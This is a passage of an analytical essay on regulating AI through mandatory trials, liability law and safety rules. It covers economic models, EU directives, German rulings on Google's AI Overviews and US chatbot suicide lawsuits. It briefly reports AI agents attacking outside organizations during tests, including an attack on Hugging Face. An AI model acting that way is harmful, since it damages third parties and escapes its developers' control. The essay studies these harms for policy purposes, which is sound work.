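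The example also depends on a 1% trial doing only 1% of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm is proportional to the number of users, which is reasonable for fraud or misinformation. The assumption fits poorly for a system that could help one user make a biological weapon, because that user might be in the trial. Restricting the trial to trustworthy people would avoid this danger but would reveal little about what malicious users would do. A cap on users also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests.

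### Whose estimate counts

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, which they treat as society's. Their conclusion depends heavily on this choice. If the developer's 0.5% is correct, society gains 4.95 less when the first period is limited to a trial, because the trial yields 0.05 and full release would yield 5. If no trial is possible and the regulator blocks the system, society forgoes a gain of 5 in each period.

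Someone who does not know which estimate is right can compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. In a single period, releasing the system loses 10 if society's estimate is right, while blocking it gives up 5 if the developer's is right. Blocking is therefore better if there is more than a one-in-three chance that society's estimate is right.

Developers and regulators may both be biased. A developer may be too optimistic because it profits from release. A regulator may be too cautious because the public will notice an accident after approval but may never hear of a good system that the regulator blocked.

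Liability can also discourage innovation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study of medical implants by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

Weil's point about agreement also applies here. If legislators and voters disagree about the danger, a regulator has no single estimate to adopt on behalf of society, so the policy depends on whom the government appoints.

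### The regulator's competence and independence

The model also requires a regulator that can interpret trial results and will act on them. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that harm to third parties is hard to measure and that the risk of regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to serve themselves, is significant. Senator Hawley worried about such capture in 2023. A captured regulator might approve a system after a bad trial, and the policy would then lose its advantage over liability.

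Guerreiro and colleagues point out that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products on a limited number of customers under supervision. But Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, found little empirical evidence on whether they are good policy. The available evidence suggests that sandboxes benefit participating technology companies, but does not show whether anyone else gains from the resulting innovation.

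Allen's finding is only indirect evidence against required testing for AI. Financial sandboxes typically relax the rules for participating companies, while the trial in the model restricts a developer that would otherwise release its system to everyone.

### When liability would be better

Guerreiro and colleagues would expect liability to work well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides disagree little, and the law can enforce damages effectively. They see the American reliance on liability as consistent with a presumption that developers know best. The European Union's AI Act, with its bans and testing in sandboxes, is closer to the policy they recommend.

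These conditions are a problem for the argument from unpredictability, because its first premise applies to developers too. Anyone who relies on this premise has to concede that developers lack at least part of the superior knowledge that makes liability attractive, though developers may still know more about what precautions cost. Unpredictability also tends to make disagreement worse, because there is less evidence to settle it.

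### The earlier version of the model

In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) instead recommended combining mandatory testing with liability. They saw it as an advantage that developers would not need approval before release.

In that version, the developer and society have the same beliefs, but the developer also chooses how novel the system will be. The more a system differs from existing ones, the more uncertain its effects are. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024) quotes Rebelo comparing this to 15th-century explorers, who faced more unknown dangers the farther they sailed from home.

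Approval after testing is not enough in this version. The regulator can stop a system that does more harm than good, but an approved system may still do some harm. A developer who isn't liable largely ignores that harm and therefore designs systems that are too novel. Full liability solves the problem because the developer takes the harm into account from the beginning. If developers cannot pay for all the harm, liability with mandatory testing still comes close to the best outcome.

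Guerreiro and colleagues found that a society cautious about release may still want a more novel system than an unregulated developer would build, because testing lets society withdraw the system if it proves harmful.

The recommendation changed because the 2026 version adds disagreement and leaves out the choice of novelty. If developers are optimistic and also decide how risky a system to build, approval can correct the release decision but not their incentives when they design the system. The 2026 result therefore does not show that liability is unnecessary when a regulator controls release.

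### Learning and irreversibility

A trial is useful only if society can act on the results. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which only the first period matters. A trial then has no later decision to inform, so the regulator should allow full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and forbid it otherwise.

A company can reverse the release of a model that runs on its own computers by switching it off, but it cannot recall copies that users have downloaded. The ideas behind a model are even harder to withdraw. Kellogg Insight notes that even if OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, many open-source applications would still contain the type of algorithm that powers it.

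Other economists make different assumptions about reversibility and about where the evidence comes from. They include Gans; Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024); and Koh and Sanguanmoo, who more recently wrote *Technology Speed Limits* (2026).

| Work | Source of evidence | Can society reverse the release? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | The passage of time | Possibly not | Gradual adoption |
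| Gans | Use by the public | Yes in one case, no in the other | Rapid adoption if reversible, more caution if not |
| Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) | Use by the public, especially the first users | Yes | Required trial, then approval |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* | Development or use | No | A limit that changes with the evidence |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Technology Speed Limits* | Development or use, and the passage of time | No | A limit on growth in each period |

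Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's danger over time, however little it uses the technology. Waiting therefore provides information but delays the benefits. They find that adoption should be gradual and typically speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

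Acemoglu and Lensman also find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough when companies do not bear all the damage they cause. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

**Learning by use.** Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he assumes that people discover harm only by using AI. In his model, use brings a benefit b in each of two periods. There is a chance m that it also does harm d in each period. If society can withdraw AI after the first period, full adoption is worthwhile when

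b − md + δ(1 − m)b ≥ 0

where δ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the expected benefit of continuing to use AI if it proves safe.

In the running example, with δ close to 1, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 1.98%, compared with 1% if nobody learned anything. At 1.9%, society would accept an expected loss of 9 in the first period for an expected gain of 9.8 in the second. At 2%, it would narrowly decide against adoption.

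Gans does not recommend a small trial in this case, because he assumes that the chance of discovering harm is proportional to the share of people who use AI. A trial on 1% of the population would detect a dangerous system only 1% of the time, so finding no harm would hardly change society's estimate of the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues favor small trials because they assume that the first users reveal the most. Their assumption suits common failures such as bad advice, while Gans's is more realistic for failures that occur once in a million uses. Some failures may appear only when very many agents interact.

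Gans also finds a reason for caution if adoption is irreversible. At a 1% chance of harm and with δ close to 1, a planner who could not withdraw AI would begin with half the population and wait for evidence before expanding access, whereas one who could withdraw it would let everyone use it at once.

Guerreiro and colleagues report that a later paper by Gans, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2025), compares technological paths and finds that taxes set in advance can achieve the best outcome. Taxes fail in Guerreiro and colleagues' model because developers have different beliefs that the regulator cannot observe.

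*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, revised November 2025) assumes that development is irreversible because people cannot unlearn how to build something. It also assumes that the company learns more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks. The regulator does not know what the company might learn, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

Koh and Sanguanmoo find that this policy is a strict limit on development or use, with no extra tax below the limit. The regulator raises or lowers the limit as it learns more. Below the limit, the company can act on what it knows. If it becomes worried enough to stop, a more cautious regulator with the same information would want to stop too. But the company may want to continue when the regulator would not, so the limit is needed to stop it.

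The worst case involves what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. As long as no disaster occurs, the company's confidence grows just enough for it to keep going, while a regulator with the same information would want to stop. This pattern is plausible for dangers that give little warning, such as an engineered pandemic. Sam Altman has argued that gradual release makes AI safe because developers learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that without strict regulation, a little learning can be worse than none.

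Their result does not show that a limit is better than full liability, because in the 2024 version they exclude charges that depend on whether the technology proves harmful. They acknowledge that such charges could in principle align the company's incentives perfectly, but give practical reasons for excluding them, including that the harm may become clear only in the distant future. They also write that preparing for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but they consider it important for risky technologies.

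**Learning by both use and waiting.** In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that both expanding a technology's use and waiting can reveal its dangers. Society cannot undo expansion, while waiting delays the benefits. The policy with the best worst-case result limits how far the technology can expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts that limit as evidence arrives. The regulator has no reason to abandon this policy later. Waiting has a further advantage if safety research can make the technology less dangerous in the meantime.

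Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how high the limit should be. In June 2026, they wrote that a 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because people had learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which had not caused significant harm. The attack on Hugging Face came the following month. Under their own account of weak optimism, a few years without a disaster would not have been enough to show that further expansion was safe.

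## How liability law treats harm that nobody foresaw

Courts make a developer pay for harm only after the victim has proved several things, and unpredictable behavior makes some of them much harder to prove. Economic models often assume instead that a liable developer pays for all the harm its system does.

Suppose a cleaning robot uses cameras and a neural network to steer itself around a shopping center. It has crossed the same floor for months without trouble, but one morning it drives into a shopper and breaks her ankle. Nobody programmed or expected it to do this. If she sues the manufacturer, what she must prove depends on the kind of liability that applies.

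| Step | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company owed her reasonable care | The company made or supplied the product | The company carried on the activity |
| Breach or defect | It took less than reasonable care | The product was not as safe as it should have been | Nothing to prove |
| Causation | The carelessness caused the injury | The defect caused the injury | The activity caused the injury |
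| Foreseeability | A reasonable person could have expected this kind of harm | Often part of deciding whether the product was defective | The harm came from the danger that makes the activity abnormal |

She must also have suffered a loss that the law compensates. A broken ankle qualifies, but lost profits or a damaged reputation may not.

### Duty, breach and defect

Unpredictability makes little difference to duty when the victim is a bystander or a customer. A company cannot blame its AI, because neither national nor international law recognizes AI as a legal person (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022, *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*). Air Canada refused to honor a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger, argued that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

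Breach is harder to prove, because under negligence the shopper has to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. If no known test would have revealed the problem, the company was not careless to miss it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes a developer that does all the standard training and testing before release, but a criminal still gets around the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

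Unpredictability can also count against the company. A company that knows it cannot predict what the robot will do can keep people out of its way, so a court might find the company careless for running the robot during opening hours.

Product liability concerns the robot's safety rather than the company's conduct. In Europe, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and shoppers are surely entitled to expect that a floor cleaner will not run into them. The robot's unpredictability may even be the defect. The American approach can be harder for the injured shopper. As Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe it, a product may count as defective if a reasonable alternative design could have avoided or limited a foreseeable risk. She might therefore need an expert to describe a neural network that would have made the robot safer.

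She would not have to take this step under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, but courts are unlikely to put floor cleaning in that category.

### Causation

A careless person is generally not liable for harm that proper care would not have prevented. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, gives the example of a stadium that should have a ten-foot fence but has a nine-foot one. The owner is liable for injuries from balls that clear the fence between nine and ten feet up, but not from higher balls, because a proper fence would not have stopped them.

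Unpredictability can defeat a claim at this point even when the manufacturer was plainly careless. Suppose it skipped a final test of 1,000 crossings, and the robot fails in this way about once in 100,000 crossings. The test would have had about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, so the shopper cannot show that it would probably have prevented her injury.

A woman whose ankle was injured when a robot drove into her would do better to argue that the robot lacked a precaution that works whatever it does. A bumper that cuts the motor at the first touch might have prevented the injury, and she can argue this without explaining why the robot hit her.

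### Proof in an opaque system

Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined how hard it is to prove fault or a defect in three cases, involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They found considerable difficulties even when they assumed that the defendant cooperates and hands over its documentation, training data and logs. They concluded that the law should ease the victim's burden of proof.

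They trace these difficulties to four features of some AI systems. The systems learn correlations instead of causes, nobody can easily see how they reach a result, they respond unpredictably to new situations, and some keep learning while in use. For example, a vision system may fail to recognize an object under new lighting or against a new background.

In the shopper's case, the center may have changed its lights that week. Her expert could feed the recorded images into the network and see it fail to detect her again, but still not know which mistake, if any, caused the failure. The training images may have included too few people in that kind of light. The fault might also lie with the company that labeled the images, the supplier of the camera, a software update or the center's own staff. If the network has kept learning since the accident, the expert may not have the original version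 to examine.

Proving why the robot hit her is hard, even though proving that it did is easy. Premise 3 of the argument from unpredictability is that a court can work without a prediction because the harm has already occurred. This premise therefore holds best where liability does not depend on why the robot hit her. In a negligence case, the court has to work out what the company should have predicted, which may be as hard as making the prediction beforehand.

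### The foreseeability gap

A victim who proves fault and causation can still lose if nobody could have expected the harm. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) reports legal writer Curtis Karnow's argument that truly autonomous robots may escape every classic American tort doctrine. They interact with their surroundings in such complicated ways that neither their actions nor the resulting harm need be foreseeable in the legal sense. Strict liability may not solve this problem, because Karnow finds that foreseeability is central to it too. Weil, who favors strict liability, also describes it as covering "all foreseeable harms" that arise from an activity's inherent danger.

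Erdélyi and Erdélyi extend the point beyond American tort law. For instance, a party that breaks an international sales contract owes damages only for losses it foresaw or should have foreseen.

The usual reply is that the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact event need not be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned an eight-year-old boy. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, the shopper does not have to show that anyone foresaw a failure under new lights, because everybody knows that a heavy moving machine can hit people.

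This reply covers many AI accidents, but how many depends on how a court describes the harm. Suppose the robot can open doors and starts leaving a storeroom unlocked to clean faster, and a thief walks in. A court may find it unforeseeable that a cleaning robot would assist a theft, but it would probably find it foreseeable that a machine able to open doors might leave one open. If courts describe the harm broadly enough, some harm is always foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing.

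Foreseeability also depends on the evidence in each lawsuit. In 1951, oil that had leaked from the ship *Wagon Mound* caught fire in Sydney Harbour. In 1961, the owners of a damaged wharf lost their claim for the fire because the court accepted that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. Five years later, the owners of two other ships won their claim for the same fire by showing that a competent ship's engineer would have recognized a small but real risk. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes its test results may be giving future claimants evidence.

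Erdélyi and Erdélyi do not think courts can close the gap by stretching existing rules. They propose guarantee schemes, modeled on those that protect the financial system, to compensate people whose lawsuits would fail or cost too much because the harm was unforeseeable. The AI industry would fund all or part of the schemes. Like Howell's compensation funds, they would encourage care only if riskier developers paid more.

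### Whether liability for unforeseen harm deters anything

Liability can encourage care even against risks that nobody has identified, because some precautions, like the security software in Sarel's example, protect against many dangers at once. According to Ben-Shahar's survey of the economics of causation, a company under strict liability takes the right amount of care as long as it has to pay in every situation where care would have reduced the harm. If courts excuse the company in some of those situations, it takes too little care.

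Suppose the bumper costs $300,000 for a fleet of robots. It would prevent $200,000 of expected harm from accidents the manufacturer has foreseen and another $200,000 from accidents it has not. If courts excuse unforeseen accidents, the bumper saves the manufacturer only $200,000 in liability, so the manufacturer will not buy it. If courts hold the manufacturer liable for every accident, the bumper saves $400,000 and is worth buying.

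To make the right choice, the company needs only a rough estimate, perhaps from earlier robots, of how much harm comes from causes that nobody listed, which is a kind of rate prediction. Without that estimate, the company has no reason to change its behavior, and liability only compensates the victim.

Strict liability also affects whether the company sells the robot at all, which is useful when no precaution could prevent the harm. But Ben-Shahar warns that liability can discourage a worthwhile activity if it covers losses that would have happened anyway. An AI example would be a fraud that a criminal would have committed just as successfully without the model.

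Liability for unforeseen harm can also give a company an incentive to research its own risks, as the earlier comparison of strict liability with negligence showed. The strength of that incentive depends on whether the law excuses harm from risks that nobody could have discovered.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses several of these problems. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service on or after that date, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones.

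The new directive defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, within its control. It also cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

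The directive does not require the shopper to prove that the company was careless. She still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but she gets help. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the robot was defective if any of the following is true:

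- The company fails to disclose that evidence.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Driving into a shopper looks like an obvious malfunction, so the shopper would probably benefit from the third presumption. A patient who took bad advice from a medical chatbot might not, because the advice could have looked sensible. In such cases, the court must still presume the defect, the causal link or both if the victim shows they are likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

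Unpredictability can be a defense, because a company is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defense. The test is objective, so the defense fails if others could have found the defect, even if the company never looked for it. If the company keeps control of the product, for example by supplying updates, the relevant knowledge includes what becomes available while it has that control.

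How much this defense will protect AI developers is uncertain. A manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered that this network would fail under those lights. The shopper could answer that the defect was a general tendency to miss people in unfamiliar conditions, and that researchers have known about such tendencies for years. The more often developers warn that their systems are unpredictable, the harder it will be for them to argue that such a defect was undiscoverable.

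The defense also gives a company reason to look for every defect that existing methods could reveal, but less reason to invent a better method. If the new method finds a defect, the company can no longer say that discovery was impossible. The directive allows countries to keep existing rules that remove the defense if they notify the European Commission by December 9, or to introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies them.

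The directive leaves many losses uncovered. It compensates people, but not companies, for death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to their property, unless they use it only for work, and to their data, unless they use it for work at all. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive after the attack of July 2026, and a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime cannot claim for reputational damage alone.

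### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. It would have helped victims who sue under national negligence rules by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a developer's fault caused the harm. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Pressure to bring it back grew after AI agents attacked outside organizations during tests. In an interview in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law. They thought it did not fully protect the public or European businesses when large companies run experiments that cause harm.

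Parliament debated the matter on October 22, 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake." Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development. She said nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes at home. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and accused the other side of living on a different planet.

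The Commission blamed national governments for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Soares (2026) quotes Commissioner Jozef Síkela as saying there was "a big reluctance by the Council," where those governments vote. Síkela added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, had argued in an earlier interview that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating anyone. Soares notes that without the withdrawn directive, victims still have trouble proving fault and causation.

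The two sides did not divide neatly by party. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection system with both mandatory testing before release and liability requirements.

### Google's AI summaries in German courts

A German court has held Google responsible for a statement that nobody at the company wrote or expected. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publisher. The search produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google shows above its results, which associated the publisher and a related company with fraud and subscription traps. The AI had confused them with other businesses, and none of the pages the summary linked to made that association.

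On May 28, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). The publishers received no damages.

German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused Google this protection because the summary contained new statements in the AI's own words. They attributed those statements to Google because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links, but the court held that a user's ability to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it.

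This kind of claim does not require fault, so it did not matter whether Google could have foreseen the error. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) interprets the decision as basing responsibility on control rather than on understanding of every output.

Unpredictability even helped the publishers. Google pointed out that its system now produced different summaries instead of the disputed ones. The court replied that, given how the algorithms work, nobody could rule out that the statements would return. Google had also not signed a binding promise to prevent this, so the injunction was still necessary. The court made Google bear the uncertainty, so the judges did not have to predict what the AI would do. A licensing authority does much the same when it rejects a system because the applicant cannot show that it is safe.

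The decision would help less with a claim for damages. For such an injury, German law generally requires the claimant to show intent or negligence, so foreseeability would matter again.

Google might find it hard to deny that it could expect some AI Overviews to be false, even if it could not know which publisher would suffer. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of AI Overviews and calculates that, at more than five trillion searches a year, Google publishes 16,000 faulty summaries every second. The true number is lower, because the calculation assumes that every search produces a summary.

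The law is not settled. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google has announced an appeal, and suggests that some AI companies might leave a country that adopted the Munich position. Vetrugno thinks German courts are converging, since courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability on other legal grounds, though the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. But *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, describes a Berlin decision of June 1 in Google's favor. AI Overviews had named cheap imitations of branded perfumes, and the court found that Google had not used the trademarks itself. Those summaries stayed close to the linked pages, so the decision does not necessarily conflict with the Munich ruling.

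### American lawsuits against chatbot companies

In the United States, the leading product-liability cases concern chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. American courts are usually reluctant to treat software as a product, so the ruling was a departure, though only a preliminary one. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or the harm foreseeable.

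In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI in a California court. They claimed that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. OpenAI denied responsibility, citing misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT among other defenses.

That defense shows how a developer can use premise 1 against a victim. It is weaker when the developer already knows about the general problem. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the parents sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Nobody could have predicted the particular exchanges with this user, but a court could find that harm to some vulnerable user was foreseeable.

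### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil would avoid many of these disputes by treating the development of the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. The law reserves this category for uncommon activities that create large risks even when people are careful, and he thinks building powerful systems nobody understands qualifies.

Weil favors strict liability mainly because careful developers may still build dangerous systems. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so a company can follow every recognized practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. Under strict liability, the company might delay release until safety methods improve. Weil adds that no regulator can write rules that ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. But ensuring safety is too demanding a standard for comparing rules with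 liability, because strict liability cannot ensure it either.

Weil expects liability to hinder innovation only slightly. If a system's benefits exceed its risks, customers should be willing to pay prices that cover the damages. This argument holds only if the developer can earn enough from those benefits. A free model that helps millions of students may be worth far more to society than it earns, and full liability could then stop a release that does more good than harm. Weil recognizes a similar problem with safety research, which companies underfund because their competitors benefit from it too.

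Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that strict liability merely sidesteps the problems of fault and foreseeability. They also think it would punish developers unduly, inhibit innovation and upset the balance that existing law tries to strike. A victim may not mind if a court sidesteps these problems. But if Karnow is right that strict liability also depends on foreseeability, a court could not avoid that problem entirely. It would have to decide which harms arise from the danger that makes AI development abnormal. Cyberattacks would probably qualify, but an ankle broken by a robot in a shopping center might not, even if the robot ran on one of the most advanced models.

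Others see no need for a special rule. Erdélyi and Erdélyi cite F. Patrick Hubbard, who argued in 2016 that existing American law fairly balances safety and innovation for sophisticated robots. Courts may also hesitate to call AI development uncommon when more than a billion people use its products, although very few companies build the most advanced models.

Weil concedes that liability works poorly when the chain of causes is long. Nobody could sue over AI-generated misinformation that influenced an election. If one company publishes technical details that lead its rivals to rush out products carelessly, people harmed by those products could not realistically sue the first company. He also accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, so he proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal such a danger.

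## Harm greater than the developer can pay

The threat of damages deters a company less than it should if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full amount a court might award. This limit on liability, which Weil's concession about catastrophes points to, would remain even if developers could predict their systems perfectly.

### How limited assets weaken the incentive

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company with assets w that might do harm h behaves as if the harm were the smaller of the two. Under strict liability it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

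x + p(x) · min(w, h)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident.

Suppose an AI developer with $100 billion could cause a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $5 billion would cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%.

- Society saves 1% of $1 trillion in expected harm, or $10 billion.
- The developer saves 1% of $100 billion in expected damages, or $1 billion.

The precaution is worth twice as much to society as it costs, but the developer does not take it. Better information would not help, since the developer already knows the odds.

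The developer would take the precaution if it had at least $500 billion, because 1% of that is $5 billion. Liability can therefore work for a company that could pay for only half the harm, as long as the precaution is cheap enough. A $9 billion precaution would still be worthwhile for society, but only a developer with at least $900 billion would pay for it.

Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because a company that takes proper care then escapes liability completely. If a court would count the precaution as proper care, taking it would save the developer 2% of $100 billion instead of 1%. That is still less than the precaution costs, but the developer would need only $250 billion for the precaution to be worthwhile. However, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care requires spending money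 rather than effort. A court can also demand a precaution only if it knows that a reasonable developer would have taken it, which is often unclear when a system behaves unexpectedly.

Limited assets also give companies an incentive to do things whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. Suppose the developer would earn $8 billion by releasing the system without the precaution, and no one else would benefit. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the expected net loss to society is $12 billion. Because its assets are limited, the developer expects to pay only $2 billion in damages, which leaves it with an expected gain of $6 billion.

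An advance rule can require the precaution even if the developer could not pay for the disaster. Skipping the precaution saves the developer $5 billion and adds $1 billion to its expected damages, so any fine above $4 billion is enough to deter this if inspectors always catch it. If they catch it only one time in ten, the fine has to exceed $40 billion, which the developer can still pay. But the regulator has to know which precaution to require. Shavell adds that a company that obeys a safety rule does not pay for the harm that remains. In the example, a developer that takes the precaution gains $2 billion from release while society loses $7 billion, so the regulator would also have to forbid the release.

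### Subsidiaries, small developers and open models

Shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested, and a parent company is a shareholder of its subsidiaries. A parent worth $2 trillion could run a risky system through a subsidiary with $5 billion. If courts could reach only the subsidiary's money, the precaution would save the group $50 million. Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this incentive. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

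Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary caused. Shavell expects this to reduce risk only if the parent has assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. Pommey (2026) shows that how penalties are divided among the people responsible within a single firm can also matter when some of them cannot pay, although the usual theorem holds that the division makes no difference.

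Small developers can be judgment-proof even for ordinary harm. A start-up with $10 million that adapts another company's model for medical advice could owe injured patients several times that amount. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, says that the largest developers use contracts to shift liability to such firms. An injured patient who never signed the contract may still be able to sue the original developer, but the cost may then fall on the start-up, which has less money and less control over the model. Some contracts may instead shift liability to the large developer. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a limit on the amount.

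Open-weight models create a further difficulty because their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download, change and run it. A criminal who does so may be poor or impossible to find. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists have tended to treat these two problems as one. They need different remedies, because higher damages can correct for a rich injurer who often escapes liability but have no effect on an injurer who has already lost everything.

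The worst disasters might leave no court to award damages and nobody to collect them. Liability gives a developer no additional reason to prevent such an outcome. The people who run the company would suffer too, so they already have a reason to avoid it, but that reason reflects only their own loss, not everyone else's.

### Limited liability in theories of AI regulation

Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, argues that if an AI develops unpredictably, in ways its designers did not intend, the people and companies behind it may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Tort law would then neither deter the harm nor compensate the victims. Kovac concludes that the debate over how to control such hazards comes down to finding efficient safety rules that apply in advance. He also opposes making AI a legal person, and an AI without money would be unable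 to pay damages either.

His argument is stronger for hazards that could cause more harm than the developer can pay for than for hazards nobody has thought of. A regulator cannot write a rule aimed at a danger it has not imagined. But it can still require general precautions, such as isolating agents under test, which a developer unable to pay for the full harm may have too little reason to take voluntarily.

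Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an extension of their model of required trials. To isolate the effect of limited liability, they assume that the developer and society hold the same beliefs and that the developer can never pay more in a period than its sales revenue in that period. Charging the developer for actual harm would lead to the best outcome without that limit, but with it the charge fails to do so both during the trial and at the final release.

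A tax set in advance does better but still fails during the trial. At the final release, the regulator only has to stop a harmful system, and it can do that with a tax that takes all the revenue. In the trial, the developer also wants the information, so it may test on too many people even if it earns nothing from them. A cap on users followed by approval works in both periods because it does not depend on how much the developer can pay. The assumption that developers can pay only out of revenue understates what the largest ones could pay, since they could also use money from investors.

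Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents and may also create an extreme risk too large for full liability to be practical. They find that courts can partly make up for this by making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents. Companies then have less reason to give the AI too much autonomy, and society can benefit even if companies also do less research.

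If research makes the product safer in general, a well-designed liability rule can lead companies to choose the right amount of both autonomy and research. If companies can aim research specifically at the extreme risk, no liability rule is fully efficient. Higher damages for collisions give a company a reason to improve its brakes, but not to protect its whole fleet from an attack. In the version in *The Economic Journal* (2026), Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can work better than liability when research can be targeted this way.

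### What leading developers could pay

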